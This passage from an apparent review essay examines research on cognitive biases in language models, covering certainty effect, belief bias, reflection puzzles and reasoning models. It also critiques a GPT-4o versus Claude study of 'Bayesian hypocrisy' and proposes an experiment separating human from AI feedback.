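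The certainty effect concerns gambles. The control prompt offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, and the treatment prompt offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. Many people take the $4,000 gamble in the first case and the certain $3,000 in the second. Liking safety is not irrational in itself, but switching is inconsistent. Let u be the value a person places on a prize, with u(0) = 0. Taking the $4,000 gamble in the control version means that

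0.20 × u(4000) > 0.25 × u(3000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4000) > u(3000), so the same person should take the gamble in the treatment version too. This holds however cautious the person is.

Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. An example is the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, therefore some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. People spot the flaw more easily when the same argument is about made-up things, such as zint, thade and snaff.

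*Instructed to Bias* bases its belief scores on valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the score is the share the model correctly rejects when the conclusion is unbelievable, minus the share it correctly rejects when the argument is about made-up things. A high score means the model relies on whether the conclusion is believable to get the logic right.

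### Scores before and after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The decoy columns show separate results for decoys that favour the more expensive product and decoys that favour the cheaper one.

| Model | Tuning | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Decoy, dearer | Decoy, cheaper |
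|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | SFT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | SFT and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | SFT | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SFT | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

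In the GPT-3 family, the certainty score rose from 0.00 to 0.24 with SFT and to 0.67 in the version that also had RLHF. The belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.04 to 0.55 and then to 0.65. But Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, which had no RLHF, also had much higher belief scores than their base models. Imitating example answers can therefore raise these scores by itself, although Flan-T5's small rise on the certainty test was not statistically significant.

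A base model can score near zero on a bias test without reasoning well. In the decoy tests, the original DaVinci chose the last option almost every time. The prompts cover every order of the options, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target half of the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, whatever the products were. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. In a test with two options in both versions, the same habit would give a score of zero. A model has to understand a question before an irrelevant detail can mislead it, and on the belief test the GPT-3 models became more biased as they became more accurate.

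Base Mistral provides more direct evidence that a bias can be present but hidden. When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated examples in the prompt, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. The model had not been tuned, so the examples probably just helped it treat the prompt as a real choice. But the other base models' scores stayed low with examples.

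Preference training could still strengthen a bias that raters share. Suppose a starting model picks the $3,000 option half of the time in both versions of the certainty test. Raters favour answers with that option in 70% of treatment comparisons and 45% of control comparisons. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the reward by β, so a model that starts at even odds ends with the raters' odds raised to the power β. Training at β = 1 gives the model the same score as the raters, 0.25. Stronger optimisation at β = 3 cubes the odds, so the model picks $3,000 in 93% of treatment prompts and 35% of control prompts, for a score of 0.57.

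A rater would have trouble noticing this inconsistency. Either choice is defensible in each version, so the inconsistency appears only when someone compares answers across the two prompts, and a preference label covers answers to only one. A judge model has the same limitation. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that similar questions in the tuning data might explain the biases they found, but they did not test this. Their only evidence on RLHF is a comparison of DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, two commercial models that may have differed in other ways.

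### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later tested whether such biases come from tuning or from the base model. They used T5-11B and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because tuning had affected the two differently. The belief score for valid arguments had risen from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fallen from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. OLMo's certainty score had also fallen, from 0.00 to −0.13, so tuning does not always move a model in the human direction.

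The researchers tuned each base model, OLMo and T5, on its own dataset of example answers and on the other model's. OLMo's dataset is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, and treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space.

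If tuning data determined the biases, models tuned on the same data would lie close together. The table compares several ways of dividing the models into two groups. The k-means algorithm searches for compact groups without using any information about the models' training.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.07 | 3.29 |
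| Same tuning data | 0.028 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| Same base model | 0.104 | 2.75 | 2.04 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 2.53 | 1.85 |

The silhouette score measures how much closer a model is to its own group than to the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model did better than grouping by tuning data on every measure. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two datasets.

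They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. A more cautious reading is that the base model matters more than the tuning data, but neither explains most of the differences. A silhouette score of 0.104 indicates heavily overlapping groups. Converting the Calinski–Harabasz index into a share of the total variation, with 12 to 14 models, gives roughly 20% for grouping by base model, 13% for grouping by tuning data, and 9% for random grouping.

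Much of the rest comes from chance in training. In the three runs that tuned T5 on Flan, the scores for in-group bias, a tendency to favour one's own group, were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Across all the biases, the standard deviation between runs averaged about 0.1. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by only about 0.01.

This helps in interpreting the earlier study, which had only one version of each tuned model. DaVinci-003's certainty score was 0.43 higher than DaVinci-002's, which is more than chance would usually produce. Its lead of 0.10 on invalid arguments could easily be due to chance.

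The method may also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter tuning may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place. Tuned this way, T5 had an average belief score of only 0.10 for valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5. The results from the Llama 2 and Mistral models, which had full fine-tuning, partly address this objection.

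The swap involved only example answers for SFT. No run used preference labels, so the experiment does not compare human with AI feedback.

### Errors that disappeared

On puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, human-like errors first increased across successive OpenAI models and then nearly vanished. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 such puzzles to ten OpenAI models and people. They based the puzzles on the cognitive reflection test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the price of the rice cooker is $160, from subtracting $40 from $200, but the right answer is $80.

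| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| DaVinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger ones could parse the puzzles well enough to give the tempting wrong answers, and did so more often than people. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided these errors. The pattern was similar for 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. DaVinci-003 answered 18% of these correctly, ChatGPT 74% and GPT-4 88%.

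Preference training does not explain this rise and fall in any simple way. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), reports tempting errors in 56% of answers from BLOOM and 63% from LLaMA, two models without preference training. DaVinci-003 still made these errors 80% of the time, even though OpenAI had tuned it with RLHF.

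### Why both results can hold

DaVinci-003 did badly on both kinds of test, but GPT-4's results differed between them. It answered 96% of the reflection puzzles correctly, yet in Itzhak and colleagues' tests it scored 0.20 for the certainty effect, 0.41 for belief bias on invalid arguments, and 0.38 when a decoy favoured the more expensive product. This difference must come largely from the tests.

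One difference is that a reflection puzzle has a right answer, while no one can mark the choice of a $350 phone as wrong. A rater or a program can identify $160 as a wrong answer to the puzzle, and training can discourage it.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues found a similar division among 12 models, the newest from the GPT-4 generation. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers under probability theory, larger and newer models were usually more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger and newer models were usually less rational and more like humans. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues suspect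 that RLHF made the models' preferences more human, but they did not test this.

Models can still be biased when a task has a right answer. GPT-4 scored high on belief bias, even though a program can check whether an argument is logically valid. In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found bias in software engineering tasks too. They wrote pairs of dilemmas that were the same except for wording that nudged the reader towards the worse option, and used a logic program to confirm that both had the same right choice. The wording changed the models' decisions in 5.9% of cases for anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number or first idea, and in 35.3% for hindsight bias. For most of the eight biases, harder dilemmas made the models easier to sway.

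Written reasoning also matters. DaVinci-003 usually answered a reflection puzzle in a few words, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 worked through most of them step by step. When Hagendorff and colleagues told DaVinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its tempting errors fell from 80% to 29%, though many of the new answers were wrong in other ways. GPT-4 still got 88% right when told to answer as briefly as possible, so written reasoning explained only part of its advantage.

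Familiarity with the puzzles may explain some of the remainder. The researchers wrote new puzzles to stop models from reciting known answers, but the puzzles follow a few patterns. In one type, something doubles every day until it fills a space, and the question is when the space was half full. The answer is always one day before it was full. After seven solved examples in the prompt, DaVinci-003's accuracy on this type rose from 12% to 92%. A model trained on many such puzzles could learn the same rule, which would not help it choose consistently between phones. Sovrano and colleagues address this problem by generating new dilemmas for each round of testing, so that developers cannot train on the test.

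### Reasoning models

Since those studies, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. If hasty answers caused the biases, this training should reduce them, and it seems to do so for choices between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the prompt described gains or losses. They compared the choices with what an ideal agent would do if it always picked the option with the highest average payoff.

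The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for ordinary chat models and 0.14 for people. The reasoning models hardly reacted to order or framing, while the chat models reacted to framing even more than people did. People's correlation was low partly because the gambles came from only three basic pairs, which were designed to bring out human deviations from the ideal.

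*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no evidence that reasoning reduced bias in workplace decisions. The study compared reasoning models from four companies with closely related non-reasoning models, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. It used 30 scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, covering six biases. Models chose an option on a numbered scale, and the score was the average shift between control and treatment, divided by the length of the scale. Ignoring the direction of the shift, the reasoning models' scores were 0.03 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias.

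Anchoring was the only bias that clearly shifted the models' answers the same way as people's. It appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.16, or a shift of 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The framing score was −0.34, so the models reacted to the wording, but in the opposite direction from people. That is as inconsistent as a score of 0.34. The averages for loss aversion, confirmation bias and persistence with a failing project were also negative in every model, but with five scenarios per bias, these results are less certain.

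Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning may have pushed models past neutrality, but this is a guess. A more ordinary explanation for the large reversal in loss aversion is that a model would produce it by simply calculating average payoffs.

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 took part in both studies, so differences between the tests again explain much of the disagreement. A reasoning model can calculate the value of a gamble with stated odds, but it has no similar calculation to do when asked how much of a budget to allocate. It can reason about the budget for a thousand tokens without detecting that an irrelevant number has influenced its answer. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, though this too could be chance.

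The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. None of these studies covers the strongest current models, so they cannot show whether the remaining biases persist after the latest training.

### Closer to people or to the textbook?

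A model can become less like people without becoming less biased, as the reversed scores show. Another way to study the effect of tuning is to test how well a model predicts people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with tuned versions on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining over money. They gave each model the rules and the history of play, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next move.

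In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model did in 22. People in these games retaliate, return favours and react to an opponent's record, and tuned models were worse at anticipating this. In one-round games, the tuned models made the better prediction about four times as often as the base models, and their predictions were closer to the solutions that game theory recommends. They also made the better prediction about twice as often on simple lotteries.

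The researchers conclude that tuning moves models towards behaviour people approve of rather than the way people actually behave. This is consistent with training based on approval. However, the tuned models had usually been through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Predicting a person's choice is also different from making one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that tuning makes models' decisions more human in general.

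### Does preference training matter?

Some developers of open models release a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can compare its behavior before and after each stage. Ge and colleagues tested such copies of Olmo 3 on their gambles and found no systematic effect of DPO or of training with verifiable rewards. They suspect that SFT creates most of the difference between chat and reasoning models.

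Preference training can also produce a bias towards harmless options. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces this bias through the same family of models. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, the bias stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. It never appeared in the reasoning model, although that model also went through DPO. The chat model's preference pairs ranked ways of behaving in conversation, while the reasoning model's pairs set a strong model's solutions against a weak model's. The content of the preference labels can therefore matter more than whether a model goes through preference training.

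Social stereotypes seem to change less. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the stereotype score of a small OLMo 2 model was 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and about 0.594 after further training with verifiable rewards. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that biases about speakers of African American English persisted from pretraining after DPO on each of several preference datasets. These included HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and the OLMo preference data, which probably relies mostly on AI labels. This is close to a comparison of human and AI feedback, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. Prejudice about dialect is also a different kind of bias from reasoning errors like the certainty effect.

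No published study appears to have trained the same base model once on human preference labels and once on AI labels, then tested both versions for cognitive bias. Comparing finished products such as GPT-4o and Claude cannot isolate the effect of the label source, because their base models also differ.

The missing experiment would tune the same SFT model on the same answer pairs in every run, with people labeling the pairs in half of the runs and a judge model labeling them in the other half. It would need many runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, as they did in the data-swapping experiment, three runs with each kind of label would reliably reveal only differences of about 0.16 or more on a given bias. Ten runs with each would lower this to about 0.09. The answer pairs would also have to include choices and judgments like those in the tests, since a rater who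 only compares summaries has little chance to show a preference for certainty.

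## Do a human-feedback model and an AI-feedback model make different errors?

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave a test from social psychology to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI is the company best known for human feedback, and Anthropic is the one best known for AI feedback. Claude's answers were much more extreme, but the two finished products differ in too many ways to attribute this to the kind of feedback. The models' error also may not be quite the "Bayesian hypocrisy" named in the title.

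### The experiment with people

The test comes from Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*. A man and a woman have each performed surgery, and the question is which of them is more likely to be a doctor. The egalitarian answer is that they are equally likely, because they did the same thing. The statistical answer is that the man is more likely, provided most doctors are men and some people who perform surgery are not doctors. Cao and colleagues note that nurses carry out minor operations, such as removing skin cancers.

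In their first study, 93% of 199 participants chose "equally likely". The participants then read about Person X, who had said that the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.3, where 4 is neutral. In another study, participants received 30 cents and could share any of it with Person X. On average, they gave 4 cents if Person X had favoured the man and 10 cents if Person X had said the two were equally likely.

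Ratings varied with the occupation, with averages between 3.5 and 3.8 when the same claim concerned butchers, firefighters or construction workers. The share of men in each job cannot fully explain the difference, because it is similar for butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that status and stronger norms about equality in medicine may contribute.

Yet people used the same statistic when they made estimates themselves. In a fourth study, participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. On average, they estimated about a 70% chance that the man was the doctor. Some were then told that the man had performed surgery, and others that the woman had. The first group put the man's chance of being the doctor at 86%, and the second put the woman's at 78%. Applying Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to the participants'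 own figures gives 88% and 72%.

In the last study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot rather than a flight attendant. The average was 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. After some trivia questions, they rated Person X's claim about doctors at 3.3. Even the people who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings had tended to estimate a higher chance for the man than for the woman. Vitali and Banaji call this combination Bayesian hypocrisy.

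### Why these two models?

Vitali and Banaji chose GPT-4o to represent RLHF, which they describe as teaching a model what people find acceptable without stating it explicitly. They chose Claude to represent Constitutional AI, which uses written principles.

Vitali and Banaji predicted that training on explicit moral values would make Claude the stricter judge. They preregistered this prediction, recording it before they collected the data. One might instead expect carefully written values to make a model more consistent, or more forgiving of someone who reasons as it does.

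### The models' estimates and ratings

In Study 1, the researchers asked each model the hospital questions in 420 separate conversations. Half of the conversations were about a man who had performed surgery, and half were about a woman who had. The researchers also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so they could apply Bayes' rule to each model's own figures.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
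|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the doctor, before any evidence (median) | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Chance that a man who operated is the doctor (mean) | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Chance that a woman who operated is the doctor (mean) | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Answers that put nurses' surgery rate at exactly 0% | 35% | 99% | 100% |

Under Bayes' rule, the models' own figures nearly always implied 100%, and both models' estimates were only a few points too low.

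Study 2 used 840 conversations with each model and followed the last human study, with the pilot questions first, then the trivia, then Person X. GPT-4o's average estimate of the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot was 98% for a man and 92% for a woman. Claude's averages were 99% and 95%. Both models chose "equally likely" in every conversation when asked about the man and woman who had both operated, while 79% of people did. People's median rating of Person X was 3 or 4 on each of the four scales, while GPT-4o's was 2 and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness in all 840 conversations.

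The prediction about Claude was therefore right. The broader claim that models judge Person X more harshly than people do holds less well for GPT-4o. In a pilot study that used only the doctor question, GPT-4o's ratings did not differ clearly from people's (medians of 2 and 1.75). People were more lenient when they had made their own estimates first, averaging 3.3 instead of 2.3, perhaps because the task had reminded them of the statistics. GPT-4o's average rose only from 1.8 to 2.2, and Claude's stayed at 1.0.

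In the money game, the researchers told the models that they had 30 cents to divide.

| Average amount shared | Person X favoured the man | Person X said "equally likely" |
|---|---|---|
| People | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o | $0.14 | $0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.00 | $0.15 |

GPT-4o rated the first version of Person X poorly but almost always shared half of the money. Claude shared nothing in all 210 conversations with that version and half in all 210 with the other version. No money changed hands, so the amounts are better read as another kind of rating than as money that either model gave up.

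Claude also gave the egalitarian Person X a 7 on every scale, every time. A strict judge would presumably have found some fault there too, so Claude's results look more like a tendency to pick one end of the scale. Vitali and Banaji describe the uniformity as mode collapse.

Strong optimisation can produce such uniformity from either human or AI labels. Suppose a starting model rates Person X's statement "1" half the time and "2" the other half, and raters prefer "1" in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. β multiplies the reward, so a higher β means stronger optimisation. Training at β = 1 gives a model that answers "1" 60% of the time. Training on the same feedback at β = 8 raises the odds to 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, so the model answers "1" 96% of the time and seems much harsher.

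### The effect of question order

Half of the conversations began with the questions about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and half ended with them. Claude always put the chance that the doctor was the one who had operated at 100% when these questions came first, but its median was 95% when they came last. This difference is reasonable, because a model that has just estimated that no nurses perform surgery should be certain it was the doctor.

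The effects of question order are harder to defend. When the questions about surgery came first, the models' median estimates that the man was the doctor, before any evidence, were 71% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o. When those questions came last, the medians were 50% and 73%. Anyone who had tested only one order would have concluded either that the models agreed or that Claude had a far weaker gender expectation. In the pilot case, GPT-4o's estimates moved most, with a median of 95% in one order and 80% in the other. People's estimates also shifted in the hospital case, though less, and showed no clear shift in the pilot case.

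Wording affected GPT-4o's ratings too. In half of the conversations in Study 2, Person X said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. In the other half, Person X said that the woman was less likely to be one, and the order of the man and woman was reversed. GPT-4o's median rating was 2.25 for the first version and 2.00 for the second, while people rated the two versions alike.

### Is it hypocrisy?

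The charge of hypocrisy holds only if the models made the judgment they criticised, and their own figures imply that they did not do so for the doctor question.

Let p be the chance, before any evidence, that a person is the doctor. Let d be the share of doctors who perform surgery and n the share of nurses who do. Bayes' rule gives

P(doctor, given surgery) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × n).

This example assumes that the man has a 0.67 starting chance of being a doctor, the woman has a 0.33 chance, and 30% of doctors perform surgery. These numbers are close to the models' own. If no nurses operate, the second term in the denominator is zero and the result is 100% for both people. If 5% of nurses operate, the man's chance is 0.201 / (0.201 + 0.0165), or about 92%, and the woman's is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.0335), or about 75%.

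| Nurses who perform surgery | Man who operated is the doctor | Woman who operated is the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 92% | 75% |

GPT-4o and Claude put the nurses' rate at zero almost every time. If the rate is zero, "equally likely" is the correct answer, and Person X is wrong and deserves a low accuracy rating. The models may have rounded a very small rate down to zero, in which case Person X would be right by about half a percentage point, but such a small difference is weak evidence of hypocrisy.

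The models' estimates in Study 1 fit this reading. GPT-4o's estimate was one point higher for the man than for the woman, and Claude's was one point higher for the woman. People's estimates were eight points higher for the man, so the charge applies more strongly to them. But about a third of the people also said that no nurses operate, and by their own figures Person X was also wrong.

Vitali and Banaji report the zeros and treat them as a sign that the models apply rigid rules instead of graded probabilities. They also note in the supplement that the models' figures in the pilot case lead to about 100% for either sex. They do not consider how this affects the charge of hypocrisy.

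The models did worse in the pilot case, where they ranked the man higher, by about six points for GPT-4o and four for Claude. They had nearly always said that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, so Bayes' rule again required almost equal answers. The average errors in the supplement imply that GPT-4o's own figures justified no gap and Claude's justified a gap of about two points. Most of the difference was therefore a gender bias that Bayes' rule does not support. As in the human study, each conversation covered only a man or only a woman, so the unequal estimates appear only in comparisons between conversations.

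Stronger evidence of inconsistency comes from a pilot study that gets little attention in the paper. The study covered butchers, firefighters and construction workers, with 210 conversations per model for each job. In 61% of the firefighter conversations, Claude agreed that a man who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman who had. It then rated Person X, who had said the same thing, at 1.9 on average for fairness and justness. If Claude had given a neutral rating or better in every conversation where it agreed, the average could not have been below 2.8. In at least three in ten of these conversations, Claude must have agreed with the claim and also rated it as unfair or unjust.

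Even this is not strictly a contradiction, since a person can think a statement is true but unfair to say. Claude's average for accuracy and intelligence was higher, at 2.9, which is consistent with neutral ratings whenever it agreed. Still, this case is closer to ordinary hypocrisy than the doctor question is, and it does not depend on what anyone believes about nurses.

### Could Person X simply seem prejudiced?

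Cao and colleagues raised an objection to their own study, which is that a low opinion of Person X may itself be a sensible inference. A sexist and a feminist statistician could both say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, and a listener has to guess which one is speaking. Suppose that 20% of people hold sexist views about doctors and that half of these would volunteer such a remark, compared with 5% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the speaker is sexist is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. A listener who thinks poorly of Person X for this reason is being consistent, because they use base rates to judge both doctors and speakers.

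Vitali and Banaji reply that the same model had just produced its own "man is more likely" estimate in the same conversation, and that the low rating contradicts this estimate whatever led to it. This reply is only partly convincing. The shared conversation rules out a difference in setting as the explanation. But the two answers can still be compatible, because one can expect most pilots to be men and still distrust a stranger who brings up such things.

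Suspicion of prejudice explains the low fairness ratings better than the low accuracy ratings, since a bad motive does not make a statement false. But the zeros for nurses explain the accuracy ratings. Together, the two explanations can account for most of the doctor results without assuming hypocrisy.

A better test would state the facts. The prompt could say that 30% of doctors and 5% of nurses at a hospital perform surgery, and ask for both the man's chance and the woman's in the same conversation. Person X would then give the same numbers. If the model rated them as inaccurate, it would be contradicting itself. Having Person X explain the calculation in half the conversations would show how much of the low rating comes from suspected prejudice. Letting the models reason before rating would also help, because the original prompt required four numbers and "no additional text".

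### Can feedback explain the difference?

Claude gave lower ratings than GPT-4o, and the difference was far too large to be chance variation between answers. The 840 answers per model show how these two models differ, but they can't show whether the type of feedback caused the difference, because the study has only one model for each type. More answers from the same two models would not solve this problem.

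The successful prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 25% chance that Anthropic's kind of training makes a model harsher in such tests. If it does, Claude was certain to give the lower ratings. If it does not, one of the two models would probably still have given lower ratings for some other reason, and it was as likely to be Claude as GPT-4o. The result therefore doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises the reader's probability from 25% to 40%.

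There are many other possible reasons. The two companies used different pretraining data, which seems to influence cognitive biases more than tuning data does. They also used different example answers and written policies, and probably different optimisation strengths. Neither company relied on only one kind of feedback. Anthropic also used human preferences, and OpenAI had used model graders with written rules since GPT-4. A company might also give its raters or graders special instructions for sensitive topics such as sex and occupation.

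Differences between companies' models can also change from one version to the next. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard a well-known problem about breast cancer screening that requires Bayes' rule. In March 2023, ChatGPT answered correctly and Bard gave only the overall rate of the disease. In August, with the same prompt, ChatGPT was wrong and Bard was right. A model's answer to a single prompt can vary by chance, so this is weak evidence about either product. But anyone who had attributed the March result to the companies' training methods would have had to explain the opposite result in August.

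Both of Vitali and Banaji's models are now several generations old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude version from February 2025, before Anthropic replaced its list of principles with the much longer constitution of 2026. Repeating the study with current models would show whether the pattern persists. Drawing any conclusion about training methods would require several models trained with each method, preferably from developers who publish how they trained them.

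### Who labels, and by what principles?

The comparison also does not separate the source of the labels from the principles behind them. Vitali and Banaji's argument for expecting Claude to be harsher concerns explicit moral values, and it would hold whether a person or a model applied them.

Whether labels come from humans or an AI and whether the rater uses written principles can vary separately. A company can give human raters a written constitution and ask them to choose the answer that follows it better. It can also ask a judge model which answer is better without giving it any principles, as Sharma, Keh and colleagues did in their experiments with GPT-4's preferences. In a comparison between Claude and GPT-4o, a difference due to written principles would look the same as one due to AI labels.

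The content of the principles could matter more than whether the judge model has any. Anthropic has said that its earlier constitution drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources. A judge model that applies principles about equal treatment may well favour answers that reject Person X's claim. The same judge might favour milder answers if its principles stressed statistical accuracy and charity towards people who make unwelcome but correct statements. Two chat models trained on AI feedback could therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale if their judges used different principles.

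### An experiment that could isolate the cause

The experiment at the end of the last section, in which people and a judge model label the same answer pairs for the same starting model, would isolate the effect of who labels the pairs but not the effect of written principles. To separate the two, researchers could train four versions of the starting model. People would label the pairs for two versions, and a judge model would label them for the other two. Each kind of rater would follow a written constitution for one version and only a request to choose the better answer for the other.

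The table gives invented average ratings of Person X by the four trained models.

| | No constitution | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| AI labels | 2.8 | 1.4 |

In this example, the constitution lowers the rating by 1.4 points and AI labelling lowers it by 0.2. Someone who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find a 1.6-point difference and might attribute all of it to AI feedback. Comparing GPT-4o with Claude has roughly the same problem, and their base models also differ.

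Third, the constitution may affect one kind of rater more than the other. People may skim a long document or interpret it through their own views, while a judge model may apply a phrase too literally. The four-way design would reveal this too, because the constitution's effect would differ between the rows.

Several details would decide whether the results meant anything:

- **Optimisation.** All four models need the same β and the same number of training steps. Judge models tend to give more consistent labels than people do, so the reward gaps could still differ. The researchers should therefore also compare the models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, in case one kind of label simply pushes harder.
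- **The judge.** A commercial judge model has already learned its developer's policies, so it may apply unwritten principles even when the prompt contains none. The researchers could use a judge with fully documented training, or repeat the AI arms with judges from several model families.
- **The human raters.** Different groups of people should label the data for different runs. If every run used the same labels, the experiment would capture luck in training but not luck in the choice of raters.

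The researchers would also need several runs in each of the four arms, with different random seeds. Five per arm would be a reasonable start. They could then compare ten runs that used human labels with ten that used AI labels, which, by the estimate in the last section, is enough to detect a difference of about 0.09 in a bias score. Detecting whether a constitution affects people and judge models differently is harder. With the same 20 runs, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.18 or more.

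The main cost would be the human labels. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 each, 20,000 labels cost about $13,400, and the experiment would need at least two such sets, for about $26,800. Using new raters for every run would multiply that total by five, to about $134,000. Raters who had to apply a long constitution would also work more slowly. A large laboratory could easily afford this, and a university group might manage a version with fewer pairs.

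The tests should contain nothing from the training data. Anthropic's experiments with fictional dilemmas showed that training on prompts that closely match a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, so the training prompts should not include doctors, nurses or Person X. The tests could combine the version of the Person X problem with stated surgery rates, standard measures such as the certainty effect and belief bias, and questions in which the user holds a false belief. A model might well do better on one and worse on another. For instance, human labels could increase agreement with users, while a constitution about equality could make the model judge unpopular statistics more harshly. A single bias score would hide both changes.
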